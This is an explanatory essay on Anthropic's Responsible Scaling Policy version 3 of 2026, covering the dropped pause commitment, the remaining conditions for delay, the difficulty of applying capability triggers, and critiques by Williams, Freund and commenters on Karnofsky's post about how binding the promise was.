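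Anthropic once made a more definite promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general commitment to pause. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace.

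Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures, and it would then delay until it matched them. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, where Anthropic thinks pausing alone would do harm.

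The old triggers had also proved hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. In these doubtful cases it adopted the stricter safeguards anyway. The triggers therefore worked for precautions the company could manage. They were less suited to a pause, which would have been a far greater burden, and the company's uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking governments and rivals to act.

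Triggers that require expensive action also discourage honest measurement. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund note that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since the declaration could require very costly safeguards or a pause. They regret the loss of the pause commitment, which had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to the company's reputation. On balance, they would still rather the company be open about what it will do than make a promise it would not keep. They also welcome its new risk reports, due every three to six months, though the company will still largely assess itself.

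Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people had thought. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second extended this exception to cases where a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

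Commenters on Karnofsky's post objected that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. One wrote that people had relied on the promise, even in career decisions. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this but had seen few specific examples. He also said he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically. That expectation is a good reason to keep a policy open to revision, but people needed to know about it before they relied on the promise.

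Under version 3, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board. Anthropic issued four more versions between April and July 2026. It publishes each new version by the day it takes effect and lists the changes. Outsiders can see that a promise has changed, but they cannot hold the company to the earlier one. A law could let them do so, though legislators would have to correct any mistakes in it.
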